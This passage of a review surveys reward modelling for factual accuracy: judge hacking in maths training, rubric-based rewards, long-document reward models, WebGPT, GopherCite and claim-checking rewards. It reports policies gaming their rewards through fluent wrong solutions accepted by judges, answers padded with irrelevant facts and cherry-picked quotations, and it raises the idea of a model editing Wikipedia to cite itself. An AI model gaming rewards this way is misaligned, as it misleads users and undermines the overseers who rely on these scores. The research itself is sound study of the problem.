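A judge's accuracy on human-written stories may not carry over to the policy's own stories, which change throughout training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) supports this explanation. It found that reward models that were accurate on other answers but not on the policy's own trained the policy poorly. It also found that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy slowly if it gives the policy's answers nearly equal scores, because such scores provide little signal. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that accuracy among the best answers matters most. Raychev and colleagues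 could not tell which explanation applied to their judges. Their two kinds of judges also learned by different methods, so reasoning itself may not have been the cause.

With thinking judges, larger policies peaked earlier. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 130 and the 4-billion one near step 320, while the two smaller ones peaked near the end of the run, around step 460. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size made no difference. They compared policies by KL divergence rather than training steps, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. A larger policy could reach the same divergence in fewer steps, yet in their runs the larger policy had diverged less after the same number of steps. The type of judge seems to matter too, because with an answer-only judge the 8-billion-parameter policy did not peak until step 450. Each of these curves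 comes from a single run.

The judge's size also mattered. A 4-billion-parameter policy did best with a 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge, so it can help to use a judge larger than the policy it trains.

### When the gold standard is wrong

All three studies treat a model's score as the ground truth, and none is mainly about factual accuracy. If the gold model shares a proxy's mistake, a policy can exploit that mistake without the gold score falling.

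There are signs of this in the results. Gao and colleagues cite the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, described as a "structural vulnerability", which the gold model scored at 0.55. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories from the answer-only policy at its peak opened with the same line. A different model compared the best answer-only and thinking policies in two settings and preferred the answer-only stories in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to confirm the gold model's ranking.

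Mathematics problems with known answers avoid this difficulty. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school mathematics, using judges that assessed whether solutions were correct without seeing the right answer. The table shows the results over 150 steps with three judges from the same model family.

| Policy | Judge | Solutions the judge accepted | Solutions that were correct |
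|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5B | 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5B | 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 1.5B | 3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 1.5B | 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

The judges accepted more and more solutions, but accuracy stayed flat or fell. When the larger policy was trained the same way but with a correctness reward, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so it was able to learn from these problems. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with the correctness reward. The wrong solutions that the judges accepted were often fluent. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

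Larger judges were harder to fool, but Wang also asked whether a judge's own ability matters more than its lead over the policy. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a bigger lead over the 0.5-billion policy than the 7-billion judge had over the 1.5-billion one, yet its policy fooled it 3.5 times sooner. This suggests that the judge's own ability matters more, although twelve combinations of policy and judge were too few to be sure. Unlike in Gao and colleagues' curves, accuracy in these runs never clearly improved before it fell.

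### Medical and scientific questions

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied questions closer to ordinary factual use. Each question had a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. The reward was based on which items a judge model marked as satisfied, and three stronger models then checked the judge's markings.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the policy increasingly received undeserved credit. On medical questions, the share of newly credited items that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters showed almost the same rise with GPT-4o-mini, which supports the view that larger policies do not necessarily exploit a reward faster.

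Answers on a separate medical benchmark also got worse. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found a similar pattern in its medical experiment, where the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined while the proxy score rose to 72%.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to estimate the peak without stronger checkers. They gave the policy the rubric and had it write answers, then measured how much less likely those answers became when the policy wasn't given the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric without being given it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the checkers' scores peaked.

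Even with the stronger judge, models grading without the rubric preferred the original policy's answers to the trained policy's. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less factually correct, less relevant and less concise. Most of the improvement was on rubric items about whether an answer included something. Longer answers with more claims can satisfy more of these items, but they also give the policy more chances to be wrong.

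## Long source texts and long answers

The experiments so far mostly used short texts, such as Reddit posts and chatbot answers, but factual work often involves much longer ones. A task can be longer because the policy has to read more, write more, or take many steps before anyone judges the result.

With a longer source, the policy has to find the relevant passages before it can use them. The reward model has to find them too, or it can judge only whether an answer sounds right. The main problem for labellers is time, since checking one sentence of a summary may mean rereading a chapter.

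A longer answer gives the policy more chances to make a mistake or contradict itself. If each sentence is independently correct 99% of the time, a 5-sentence answer has no errors 95% of the time, and a 100-sentence report has none 37% of the time. The reward model has to combine the good and bad sentences into one score. Labellers have to decide whether a wrong date on one page matters more than a missing argument on another.

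Some tasks have many steps, such as taking notes on each chapter of a book and then writing a report from the notes. A mistake in the notes can ruin the report, but a reward for the report doesn't identify which note was wrong. Labellers and reward models can judge each note separately, although it may be too early to tell which details will matter.

### What labelling costs

At 250 words a minute, a 375-word post takes a minute and a half to read. If every comparison uses a new post, 60,000 comparisons take 1,500 hours of reading, not counting time spent on the answers. A 100,000-word book takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, so 60,000 comparisons that each use a new book would take 400,000 hours, or about 200 people working full time for a year.

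Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) found in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* that their labellers took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarise it.

Some of InstructGPT's labellers ranked nine answers at a time. If labellers ranked nine summaries of each book in the same way, they would produce 36 pairs per book, and the 400,000 hours would fall to about 11,000. But the reward model would learn from fewer than 1,700 books.

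### Summarising whole books

Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, where Christiano helped manage the project, split each book up so that labellers never had to read the whole of it during training. A fixed algorithm cuts the text into passages of about 600 tokens, usually at a natural break, and GPT-3 summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens. It then summarises groups of 10 to 13 of these summaries, then groups of up to 8 of the results, and so on until a single summary covers the book. An average book has about 200 passages and usually needs four rounds, all done by the same model. The prompt also includes as many earlier summaries from the same round as fit into GPT-3's 2,048-token context.

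Labellers see roughly what the model sees. They either write a summary for it to imitate or compare two of its summaries for coverage, accuracy and coherence, allowing for length. After the first round, they check each summary for closed-domain accuracy against the model-written summaries it condenses, not against the book. A summary that faithfully repeats an earlier mistake therefore counts as accurate.

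Splitting the books made labelling practical. Labellers needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, 4 minutes to write a summary and 1.5 minutes to compare two. They usually compared three summaries of the same passage in pairs, which brought the average down to 1.8 minutes per comparison. At that rate 60,000 comparisons take 1,800 hours, not much more than for Reddit posts.

Splitting also removed the long delay before a reward, because every summary received its own. However, the training does not reward a passage summary for keeping a small detail that becomes important fifty pages later.

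#### Ratings against human summaries

The team tested models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters on the 40 most popular books of 2020, which GPT-3 had not seen in training. Two labellers read each book in full, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed on which of two model summaries was better nearly 80% of the time.

More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. Some human-written summaries got the same scores, but human summaries were clearly better on average. Reward training again helped the larger policy more, beating imitation by a wide margin at 175 billion parameters and by less at 6 billion.

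Wu and colleagues also tested whether good examples alone would work as well as comparisons, which Stiennon and colleagues had not done. They used the 6-billion-parameter model and passages from the beginnings of books. Reward training with 5,000 examples and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as imitating 10,000 examples. With 10,000 of each, it did clearly better than imitating 20,000 examples, and a comparison took about a third as long to collect as an example. On this task at least, once the model had learned the basics, adding comparisons was a better use of labellers' time than collecting more examples.

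#### Where errors compound

Labellers rated the whole-book summaries much lower than the summaries from any single round. A fact usually has to pass through four rounds of summarizing to reach the final summary. If each round keeps it intact 90% of the time, it stays intact through all four only 66% of the time.

Some errors come from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that it was a marriage proposal. Clues in a mystery are also easy to lose, because they look unimportant until the end. Summaries can also include details that they should leave out. The 175-billion-parameter imitation model's best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* mentions a woman called Laura who has breast cancer, without ever explaining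 who she is. Even the better summaries often read like lists of events.

A separate test measured how much information the summaries lost. A model answered questions about books and films using only the summaries, and its score was based on how much its answers overlapped with the correct ones. It scored 21.0 with the summaries from the second-to-last round and 18.5 with the shorter final summary. The best earlier system, which searched the full text, scored 32.0.

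Training on the later rounds didn't help, though it should have reduced these errors. Models trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book, and on the summary that combined them, did about as well as models trained on all rounds. The last 175-billion-parameter model trained on all rounds was noticeably worse than the one before it, and the team couldn't explain why. Poor labels may have contributed, since labellers agreed less often when the summaries they had to condense were incoherent.

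### One score for a long answer

Wu and colleagues gave each short summary its own reward, but a policy that writes a long report in one go usually gets a single score. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning then changes the policy's weights in the direction

A Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the answer's t-th token, ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make that token more likely, and A is how much better the whole answer scored than expected. Every token gets the same A, so if a report with 29 true sentences and one false one scores better than expected, training makes the false sentence more likely too.

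Over many reports, false sentences should lower scores often enough for the policy to learn to avoid them, but this is slow. Suppose a report's score is the sum of n independent sentence scores with equal variance. The correlation between the total and any one sentence's score is then 1/√n, which is 0.58 for 3 sentences and 0.18 for 30. The number of samples needed to detect this correlation grows roughly in proportion to n, so the 30-sentence report needs about ten times as many. Each label also gives at most one bit of information, because it only records which of two reports is better, while identifying one wrong sentence out of 30 takes almost five bits.

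PPO can do somewhat better because its estimate of the expected reward changes as the model writes the answer, and a sudden drop can show where the answer went wrong. But the network that makes this estimate learns from the same whole-answer scores, so it has the same difficulty identifying which sentences matter. GRPO has no such network and normally gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

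A reward for each sentence or factual claim would let training discourage a false sentence without discouraging the true ones around it. But if the reward added up points for true claims, a model could score well by padding its answer with trivial facts, and if it measured the percentage of claims that are true, a model could score well by saying very little. An omission doesn't belong to any sentence, so it needs a separate penalty. Labelling also takes more work, because someone has to judge every claim or look up evidence for it.

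There is little direct evidence on how well this works. Wu and colleagues had labellers highlight the inaccurate and incoherent parts of summaries, but training on these highlights first didn't improve their reward models. They considered the test very exploratory and were still excited about the idea. *LongR* (2026) has more encouraging results. Qwen3 models trained on long documents did better with denser rewards than with a reward for the final outcome alone. On the longest documents in LongBench v2, a multiple-choice benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 23.0% to 39.1%. This shows that finer rewards can help a model read a long source, but it doesn't test whether they make long answers more accurate.

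### Can reward models judge long texts?

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 reward models on answers averaging about 3,000 tokens. In most of the tests, the reward model had to pick the best of four answers. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model with only 3 billion parameters had the highest overall score, 74.9%, just ahead of GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. But it scored only 57.3% on answers based on retrieved documents, compared with 87.5% on general questions. A 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 77.5% on the answers based on retrieved documents.

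Except in mathematics, other language models judged which answers were best. Those answers were longer on average, so a reward model could score somewhat higher on this test just by favouring length.

In a second experiment, more relevant to facts, the researchers placed a single factual or safety error at different points in answers of different lengths. The error's position strongly affected whether reward models caught it. Answer length affected the performance of models that write out a verdict more than that of models that only output a score.

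Long sources cause different problems. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, Long-RewardBench, with source texts of up to 128,000 tokens. They first tested four models that write out verdicts. On questions about a single document of under 1,000 tokens, one of the models was right nearly every time. By 4,000 tokens, all four scored below 50%, worse than guessing.

Llama 3.3 70B scored 0% on one task at 128,000 tokens, where random guessing would score about 50%. Poor judgement alone can't explain scores that low. With long inputs, the models' answers often didn't follow the required format or gave a verdict that contradicted the explanation. The table shows accuracy on a broader set of tasks and includes a Qwen3 model before and after the team trained it to judge long texts.

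| Judge | 4K tokens | 16K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9% | 44.5% | 45.7% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 61.4% | 59.6% | 69.8% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9% | 57.5% | 64.7% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.9% | 34.9% | 44.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3 8B after training | 60.3% | 55.5% | 64.7% | 87.0% |

Three of the judges did best on the longest texts, perhaps because the mix of tasks differs between lengths. The labels are also imperfect, because automatic measures such as ROUGE determined which answer counted as better.

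The researchers made the training data by having a strong model judge answers using only the relevant parts of a document, then putting the rest of the document back. Some of the improvement must come from following the required format. Reward models that only output a score can't get the format wrong, and they gained only about 2 points from similar training. The Qwen3 model lost 3.4 points on a benchmark of short texts.

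The team also tested whether a better judge produced a better model. One of its trained judges picked the better of two answers to questions about documents of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, and the team then trained a model to imitate the chosen answers. This improved the model's scores on a separate set of long-document tasks, while training on answers picked by ordinary reward models was not effective.

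Newer models handle length much better. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on a sample of pairs from the same benchmark. GPT-5.6 chose correctly about 81% of the time at every length from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. The accuracy of a judge with 4 billion parameters fell from 78% to 44% as length increased, although the 44% figure comes from only nine pairs.

Judging a task with many steps is harder still. In *MemoryRewardBench*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 13 models compare sets of notes that a language model had made while reading a long text in pieces, as in the book project. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 74.8% overall. On reasoning tasks, it identified the worse notes more than 90% of the time when they lacked important information, but only about half the time when they contained irrelevant additions. The benchmark counts cluttered notes as worse even if they might still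 lead to the right answer, so some of those errors may be harmless.

### From short training texts to long ones

If preferences learned on short texts carry over to long ones, developers can avoid most of these costs. According to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba's Qwen team used only short instructions for reinforcement learning because long ones were expensive and few reward models could judge them. *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives results for models that can read a million tokens but learned from preference pairs of at most 8,192 tokens. On LongBench-Chat, which scores answers about long documents out of 10, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 7.32 to 8.08 and the 14-billion-parameter model from 8.56 to 8.76. Training on short pairs clearly helped, but the team did not train a version on long pairs, so we can't tell whether that would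 have helped more.

In *SoLoPO*, Sun, Liao and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with Qwen2.5 7B, using questions that required facts from several documents. The short texts averaged 1,100 tokens, and the long versions added unrelated documents to reach an average of 7,500. In each pair, only the preferred answer matched the known right answer. The table shows scores on a separate set of questions after training with DPO.

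| Training | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 50.1 | 37.6 | 34.6 |
| Short texts | 70.9 | 63.3 | 45.3 | 46.9 |
| Long texts | 71.0 | 64.2 | 60.6 | 53.2 |
| SoLoPO | 66.4 | 64.5 | 62.7 | 57.7 |

Up to 8,000 tokens, training on short texts worked almost as well as training on long ones, but at 16,000 tokens it produced only a third of the gain. This gap depended on the training method. With SimPO and ORPO, two alternatives to DPO, the average scores for short and long training were within about 2 points of each other, and with ORPO short training scored higher.

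SoLoPO, the researchers' own method, learns preferences from short texts and adds a second term to the loss:

α |β log π(y_w | x_short) − β log π(y_w | x_long)|

This penalises the policy if adding irrelevant text changes the probability of the preferred answer, y_w, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The difference in reward between two answers to the long text equals their difference on the short text, plus any change the extra text makes to each answer's reward. If the extra text changes neither reward, a preference learned on the short text also holds on the long one. In practice, the researchers got better results by applying the penalty only to the preferred answer. SoLoPO also cut DPO's training time by 52% for texts of 9,000 tokens.

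This works only if someone can separate the relevant text from the rest. A summary of a novel depends on the whole novel, so there is no short version to learn from.

Researchers have also begun to apply reinforcement learning directly to long documents. *QwenLong-L1* (2025) lengthens the texts in stages to keep training stable, and *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) trains Qwen3 models with up to 30 billion parameters, extending one model's context length from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens. Both mainly test whether models can answer questions about long documents. Neither these projects nor the work of Sun and colleagues included human comparisons of long reports, so it is still largely an assumption that training on human preferences about short answers improves long ones.

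*LongPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses neither human labels nor known answers. The model writes a question from an excerpt of up to 32,000 tokens, then answers it twice, once from the excerpt and once from the whole document, and training favours the answer based on the excerpt. This raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's score on a set of tasks longer than 100,000 tokens by about 25 points, to 39.3, compared with 34.8 for GPT-4. The method assumes that the excerpt contains everything the model needs. That is often reasonable because the question comes from the excerpt, but an excerpt can also mislead, as the invitation to dance in *Pride and Prejudice* did.

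## Answers that can be checked against a source

An excerpt can help a labeller as well as a policy. Someone who knows no medicine can't say whether an answer about a drug is true, but can usually say whether a passage from a medical reference book supports it. With the passage supplied, the labeller judges closed-domain accuracy instead of open-domain accuracy, but must also judge whether to trust the source.

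In 2021 and 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind each trained a very large model to supply this evidence with its answers.

### GPT-3 with a web browser

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step the model reads the question, part of the current page and a summary of its actions so far, then issues a command to search Bing, follow a link, scroll, look for a phrase or quote a passage. After at most 100 actions it stops browsing and writes a paragraph-length answer from the passages it has quoted.

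Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a collection from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Contractors first answered about 6,000 questions with the same browser, taking around 15 minutes each, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then compared about 21,500 pairs of the models' answers, taking around 10 minutes a pair, and did not have to research the facts themselves. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge, and avoiding unsupported claims was the most important criterion. The contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time.

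The team used the reward model in two ways, PPO and best-of-n sampling. Labellers preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time, but preferred the PPO model's answer only 58% of the time. Combining the two methods added little to best-of-64 alone. Best-of-64 probably did better partly because the policy can visit many more websites over 64 attempts, and the reward model scores the answers after the browsing is done. PPO also made the policy's answers less varied. Because most of the reward model's training data came from imitation and best-of-n models, PPO may also have over-optimised it more easily.

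Labellers preferred the best-of-64 answers from the 175-billion-parameter model to the contractors' own answers 56% of the time. Imitation alone would not normally be expected to pass 50%, so the comparisons probably helped. The model also beat the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For that test, the team removed the references and hired new labellers with much shorter instructions. The team considered this result less meaningful, partly because facts are hard to check without references.

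On TruthfulQA, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. The share that were both rose with model size for WebGPT, but not for GPT-3 without the browser. GPT-3 could avoid falsehoods by saying little. With one standard prompt, it answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, while WebGPT almost always attempted an answer.

Browsing also helped with simple factual questions. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 got 58.7% of questions right after a little fine-tuning and 69.5% when it could also read the browsing model's answer. The improvement came from looking things up, so it isn't evidence of latent knowledge.

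### Exact quotations

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. A program sends the question to Google unchanged, so GopherCite doesn't choose its own searches. The model reads long extracts from the results, then writes a short answer followed by one quotation. While the model is quoting, the program allows only tokens that continue the source text exactly, so the model can't invent a quotation.

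Labellers decided whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. An answer can pass one test and fail the other. For example, when asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that does. It quoted a page that supported this claim, but the claim doesn't explain why the seeds are there.

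The reward model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 33,000 comparisons. The labellers and the model had the quotation but not the rest of the page, so neither could detect a retraction in the next paragraph. The table shows how often labellers judged an answer both plausible and supported.

| | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, one answer | 50% | 36% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 61% | 46% |
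| Imitation, best of 64 | 80% | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of several | 75% | 67% |

("Several" means 64 for Natural Questions and 16 for ELI5.)

Human-written answers to the Natural Questions items, with their evidence, passed 83.5% of the time. Each test had only about 120 questions, so the gap between 75% and 80% could easily be due to chance. Choosing among many answers helps by much more than this gap, as it did for WebGPT.

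#### Declining to answer

Menick and colleagues also had the system reply "I don't know" whenever the reward model's score fell below a threshold. When it attempted 70% of the questions, over 90% of its answers to Natural Questions were plausible and supported, as were over 80% of its answers to ELI5. Using the reward model's score to decide which questions to skip worked better than using the probability the policy assigned to its own answer.

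When the system declines questions, it also withholds some good answers, which these percentages don't show. On 100 Natural Questions items, the system originally gave about 80 good answers. If it attempts only 70 and 90% of those answers are good, it gives 63 good answers, so it withholds about 17 good answers to avoid 13 bad ones. The tradeoff was better on ELI5, where it withheld roughly 11 good answers to avoid 19 bad ones.

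One threshold worked for every question, which is a little surprising because training on comparisons doesn't put different questions' scores on a common scale. GopherCite's reward model also learned to predict whether a single answer was plausible and supported, which may have helped.

### How a supported answer can be false

GopherCite did badly on TruthfulQA. Labellers found 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% true and informative, hardly more than the 21% for the original Gopher model without search. The share of true answers fell from 31% to 22% because GopherCite gave answers to questions Gopher had avoided.

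When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. It also claimed that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, and supported this with a quotation about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The labellers' comments suggest they knew these claims weren't literally true, so clearer instructions might have prevented some of the mistakes. The requirement to quote a source also contributed, because hardly anyone has published a page explaining that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, which left little to quote for the true answer. GopherCite correctly rejected the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, which many articles debunk.

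Other false answers can pass the check even with a serious source. The source may be mistaken, or the model may cite the one study that found an effect and ignore several that failed to replicate it. Some true claims also have no short quotation to support them. For example, showing that no US president was ever an AI researcher would require listing every president's occupations.

Training can make selective quotation worse, because the reward depends on whether the evidence looks convincing. If 1 page in 100 appears to support some false claim, a model that reads 100 independent pages has a 63% chance of finding at least one such page, compared with 1% for a model that reads a single page. Nakano and colleagues warned that their method encouraged this cherry-picking, and saw early signs of it in WebGPT's tendency to accept assumptions built into a question. WebGPT could only search and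 follow links, but they pointed out that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia and then cite its own edit.

### Rewards that check each claim

Paying people to check a long answer costs an estimated $4, so researchers have automated the work. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, a search engine searches for evidence on each, and a language model labels each claim as supported by the evidence or not. If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports F of them, its factual precision is F/T.

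Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used such a checker, called VeriScore, as a reward. They started from the observation that models trained to reason at length on mathematics and code had become less accurate about facts. On six sets of questions that call for long answers, DeepSeek-R1 had an average precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without that training. Alibaba's QwQ scored 38.3%, and its counterpart scored 51.4%.

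VeriScore took about two minutes to check an answer, which is too slow for a method that must score every fresh sample. By running the steps in parallel, the team cut this to under five seconds. An answer in the right format then earned

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ B

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator so that an answer with no claims scores zero. The second term rewards detail. B is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise, so the third term rewards relevance and general quality. λ and μ are weights.

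Precision alone can favour a short answer. Nine claims, all true, score 9/10 = 0.90, while 50 claims of which 45 are true score 45/51 = 0.88. With λ = 0.1, the detail term raises these scores to 1.13 and 1.27, so the longer answer scores higher. But the policy can then increase its reward by adding true statements the user did not ask for. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details about his work were not readily available, and offered information about immigration law instead. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

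The team trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, first by imitation and then with either DPO or GRPO. The table gives averages over the six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original's.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Imitation | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
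| Imitation, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO, precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| GRPO, all three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| GRPO, all three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

(All the GRPO models also started from the imitation model.)

GPT-4o gave its lowest rating to the model that was most accurate by the checker's count. That model's answers contained more true statements, but many were general and had little bearing on the question. Adding the relevance term largely fixed this, though it lowered precision by a few points. Chen and colleagues chose the version with precision and relevance as their main model, so λ was zero and the detail term did not contribute to the headline result. When λ was 0.1, the answers were padded again.

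DPO reached almost the same precision as the main model, but its answers were preferred much less often. This must be partly because the team chose the DPO pairs for their difference in precision, without regard to relevance. Even GRPO with precision as its only reward did better than DPO on preference, so training on newly generated answers probably helped too.

The main weakness of these results is that no person checked them. The evaluation used the original, slower VeriScore with different language models, but the method was the same, so a policy that had learned to exploit VeriScore's blind spots could still score well.

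#### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Reasoning models write out many steps before they answer, and an error in an early step can carry through to the end. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, looked at 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 had not. Most of R1's mistakes came from false steps in its reasoning. The usual correctness reward does not score these steps, so it can reinforce a false step that comes before a right answer.

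One method compares every sentence of the reasoning with Wikipedia passages supplied for the question. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The method adds the average score to the reward for a correct final answer. It also adjusts training for individual sentences. If an answer did better than the others in its group but one sentence contradicts the evidence, training makes that sentence less likely and the rest more likely. In an answer that did worse, training makes a supported sentence more likely and the rest less likely. This addresses the problem of a long report with a single false sentence where suitable evidence is available.

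Li and Ng trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. Its share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and its score on school mathematics problems rose from 65.2% to 89.5%. On HaluEval, which requires choosing the correct one of two answers, its score rose from 48.0%, about chance, to 83.0%. Ordinary GRPO on the same data produced smaller gains. Using more than 2,000 factual questions did not improve HaluEval results further.

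This reward can also be gamed. A vague sentence scores 0, while a specific but false one scores −1, so a policy could avoid the penalty by being vague. It could also offset an error with statements that are easy to support, since nine supported sentences and one false one average (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Responses were about as long as with ordinary GRPO, which suggests that the policy wasn't simply padding them, but doesn't rule out vagueness.

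*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training and adds a preference score and a penalty for excessive length. Unlike precision, a checklist can also show what an answer has left out. *FARCA* (2026) scores the facts in a model's reasoning and gives more weight to the more reliable checks.

*Only Say What You Know* (2026) tries to make long answers reflect the model's confidence. It compares its method with Chen and colleagues' reward and with a simpler two-valued reward. A two-valued reward can favour short answers very strongly if a single error loses the whole reward.

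### When it pays to answer

A short answer can be the best one rather than a way of cheating. If a model doesn't know something, it should say so, and whether training encourages this depends on how that answer is rewarded.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is at least 0 and less than 1. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

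p − (1 − p) t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. A model that maximises its score should therefore answer when its confidence is above t and decline when it is below.

At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Answering with 90% confidence gains 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average. Answering with 60% confidence scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, and at exactly 75% confidence, answering makes no difference. A medical service might want t = 0.9, which deducts 9 points for a mistake, while a quiz team might accept a much lower t.

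Most benchmarks use t = 0. They give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a major reason why models still state falsehoods confidently after training, since developers want good scores on the leading benchmarks. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

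Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 questions out of 100. The first declines the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 of them right. Under ordinary marking, the first scores 60 and the second 64. At t = 0.75, each wrong answer loses 3 points, so the first still scores 60 but the second scores 64 − 36 × 3 = −44. Kalai and colleagues conclude that the main benchmarks' own scoring has to change, because a few extra tests for hallucination won't be enough while those benchmarks reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a similar argument about reward models that favour confident, detailed answers.

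Guessing begins before reward training. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained base model will make some errors even if its training text contains none. Their proof classifies statements as true or false by the probability the base model assigns to them. The rate at which the model generates false statements is at least roughly twice the error rate of this classification. Birthdays are a good example because they can't be inferred from other facts about a person. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Fine-tuning can then teach the model to decline to answer, but only if declining earns more reward than guessing.

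#### An experiment with rewarded refusals

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, gave a model credit for refusing. A right answer earned 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. In general, if these three rewards are a, b and c, answering pays when p is greater than

(b − c)/(a − c)

For KnowRL this is 2/3. The full reward also gave one point for correct format and up to one more for the share of facts in the model's reasoning that a knowledge base supported.

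The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and tested it on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. Wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7% and refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%, while right answers stayed at 1.7%, or 5 questions out of 300. The model became less misleading, but with so few right answers to begin with, the test can't show whether it had learned which questions it knew. Refusing at random would have produced much the same results.

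Further runs show that the credit for refusing did most of the work.

| Reward (each includes format) | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 74.0% | 24.0% |
| Supported reasoning | 80.7% | 17.3% |
| Right, refused or wrong | 60.7% | 37.3% |
| Both (KnowRL) | 57.7% | 40.7% |
| Both, but a refusal earns −1 | 78.7% | 20.3% |

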